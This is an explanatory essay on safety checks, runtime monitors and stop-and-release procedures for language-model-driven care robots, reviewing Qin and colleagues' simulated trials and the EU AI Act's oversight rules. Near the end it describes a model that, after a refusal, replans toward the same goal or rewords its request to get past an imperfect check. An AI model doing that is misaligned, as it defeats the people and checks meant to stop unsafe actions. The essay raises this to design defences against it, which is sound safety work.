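Qin and colleagues' framework includes a check that can allow, deny or escalate an action, or modify it, for instance by lowering the speed near people. The researchers tested the framework in 1,000 randomised trials with a simulated arm on a mobile base. Half of the trials included an unauthorised action. In the other half, a problem arose after the action had begun, such as excessive force, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming too close.

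The check intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorised actions and refused no legitimate ones. Two simpler filters, modelled on the earlier systems AutoRT and RoboGuard, also intercepted 96.2%, while a basic set of fixed rules intercepted 59.5%. The result supports checking actions before they begin, but gives no reason to prefer this framework to a simpler filter. Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of false refusals to the simulation's clear line between permitted and forbidden actions, and expect some false refusals on real robots.

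The framework's main addition is a monitor that keeps watching after an action has begun. Without any monitoring, the simulated robot carried on after every violation, but with the monitor it did so after 22.2% of them.

The monitor detected 61.3% of violations, but this figure mostly reflects probabilities that the researchers set in advance. For each violation, the software drew at random whether the monitor detected it, so the monitor didn't have to recognise anything in simulated sensor data. The detection probabilities for the four kinds of environment were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which average 0.6. The test shows what a monitor of a given quality would achieve, but not whether anybody can build one that good.

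The 22.2% rate of unsafe continuation also seems to leave out some of the most important cases, in which the robot carried on beside a person it was set to ignore. The monitor detected 61.3% of violations, so it missed 38.7%, well above the 22.2%. The gap probably comes from people who approached the robot, because the monitor is designed to ignore them except in its setting for spaces shared with humans. When the researchers varied the monitor's sensitivity, the rates of detection and unsafe continuation added up to 79.6% at every low setting they reported, and to 96.4% once the monitor began to respond to people. The difference of 16.8 points almost exactly matches the share of violations that involved a person, which was one in six.

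Overall, the monitor detected only 24.8% of the people who came too close. A care robot would use the setting for shared spaces, where the monitor must have detected most of them. But safety then depends on someone choosing the right setting, and a robot left in test mode after maintenance might ignore the patient's visitors.

With the framework, the robot recovered from 90.7% of failures such as a bad grasp or a blocked path, compared with 33.4% without it. Returning to an earlier safe state worked only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions have nothing to reverse. If going back is this unreliable, a care robot lifting a patient needs a second way to lower them.

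The trials also simulated a person's approval, using software that generated the answers at random. They confirmed that the check blocks actions nobody has approved, but did not test whether a real person would decide well or quickly. The check itself took less than a millionth of a second. Even if a real robot's messaging adds half a millisecond, almost all of the delay comes from waiting for people to answer and for the robot to move. Qin and colleagues have left tests on a physical robot for later.

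### Stopping without the model's cooperation

Instructing the model to stop is not a reliable way to stop the robot, because the model may take seconds to respond, lose its connection to the cloud, or misinterpret the situation. The model has also just proposed an unacceptable action. Even without a fault, it might plan another way to reach the same goal, because the goal is still in its instructions.

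The stop should therefore go straight to the controller that drives the motors, and the controller should ignore the model's commands until someone releases the robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that local protection against collisions and excessive force be independent of the model, which should have no direct way to override it. Similarly, the learned model in the August 2026 design can only rank movements that the shield has already accepted, so a bad prediction can make the robot choose a worse movement but not a forbidden one.

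Refusing an action in software works only if every command to the motors goes through the check. In the logs from Qin and colleagues' simulation, no action under their framework bypassed the check. This is easier to ensure in a simulation than on a real robot, where a maintenance tool or a second program might be able to command the motors directly.

The controller also has to report the stop to the model. Otherwise the model may go on planning as if the patient were already in the wheelchair. The survey also recommends that each command expire after a limited time, so that a movement from the old plan does not start after the stop.

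Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The system must be able "to come to a halt in a safe state", which Eide and Holt take to mean a safe halt rather than an immediate switch-off. Their reading seems right, and it would allow a care robot to lower a patient before stopping. But Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit, so the manufacturer has to work out both for each task. It also doesn't mention language models, although a person who can only ask the model to stop hardly controls the robot.

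Not every robot is a high-risk system under the Act. A robot is more likely to qualify because its AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as some medical devices, than because it falls under the first category of the Act's Annex III. Qin and colleagues place autonomous machines in general in that category, but it covers biometrics. Eide and Holt note that an amendment has postponed some of the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027.

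### Locking out a machine that is already moving

The alcohol ignition interlock, which courts order for some drivers convicted of drink-driving, is an example of a controlled lockout. The driver has to blow into the device before starting the car, and the engine won't start if the sample contains too much alcohol. The device also requires samples during the drive. If the driver fails or ignores one of these retests, the device leaves the engine running but records the event and sets off an alarm, typically the horn and flashing lights, that continues until the driver switches off the engine.

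The interlock therefore responds differently to the same evidence of alcohol depending on whether the car is parked or moving. A parked car is already in a safe state, so the interlock can keep it there. Cutting the engine at 100 km/h would leave a possibly drunk driver in fast traffic without power, and soon without full power assistance for the brakes and steering. Once the driver has stopped and switched off the engine, the interlock can block the next start.

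The interlock's weakness is that it relies on the driver to pull over. A robot can do better because its fallback can finish the movement itself.

For the care robot, the strictest check should come before the lift, when a refusal leaves the patient lying in bed. While she is in the air, a refusal should block new tasks but leave the robot able to hold her, lower her, brake and call for help. Once she is supported again, the robot can lock itself out fully. A rule that permission to pick something up includes permission to put it down would cover most of this. The mission's expiry at 14:30 would then block the next lift without interrupting the current one.

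### Who may release the robot

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives authorising restarts after failures as an example of the control people should have over a robot. Who should authorise a restart depends on what caused the failure. A carer at the bedside can see whether the wheelchair's brake is on, and so could release the robot after its camera was blocked. The carer probably can't tell whether a load sensor has drifted, so that failure needs a technician. If the model keeps proposing dangerous steps, every robot that uses it may have the same problem, so the manufacturer should decide whether to restart the robot.

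The evidence needed to release the stop should also match its cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that recovery has to restore the conditions the task needs, for example by looking again, regrasping, recalibrating a sensor or having a person inspect the robot. For the blocked camera, the evidence might be a clear view of the brake and the carer's confirmation that the patient is secure. Like a factory arm's manual reset, the release shouldn't itself start any movement.

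An approval can also go out of date. In Fatmi's scheme, a person's approval is added to the information that the check uses and the check runs again, so approval alone doesn't permit the action. This would suit the care robot, because someone might move the wheelchair while the carer is deciding. But a robot's measured state is never exactly the same twice, so its designer has to specify which changes cancel an approval. For example, an approval should be cancelled if the wheelchair has moved 20 cm, but not if a joint angle has changed by a tiny amount.

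The robot may be able to retry, up to a limit, before it calls anyone. To illustrate where that limit might lie, suppose 90% of refusals have a temporary cause that each retry has an 80% chance of clearing, and retrying never clears the other 10%.

| Retries that have already failed | Chance that the next one works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 5% |

On these numbers, two or three retries are reasonable and a fourth is nearly pointless. The robot should set the patient down before retrying so that she isn't left hanging.

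Retries also give an imperfect check more chances to make a mistake. If a check wrongly permits a forbidden action 3.8% of the time, and its errors are independent, ten attempts have a 32% chance of getting the action through. A model that rewords its request after each refusal could make those attempts quickly. Fatmi's scheme converts equivalent requests into one standard form before checking them. If a robot counted retries by their standard form, rewording a request wouldn't reset the count. A simple counter outside the model should enforce the retry limit. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, the monitor detected only 69.7% of the cases in which the robot had exceeded its limit, although a counter could have caught them all.

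After more serious cases, a robot should return to service more slowly. Eide and Holt propose that a robot whose authority has been suspended or reduced should first work in a mode where a person confirms each consequential action in advance. It would then go through a supervised trial, followed by an audit of the cause and the repair. They would also require full recertification if the robot's authorisation had been revoked. This process would be excessive for a blocked camera, but it seems reasonable after a robot has dropped a patient. They also point out that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems instead of fixing them.
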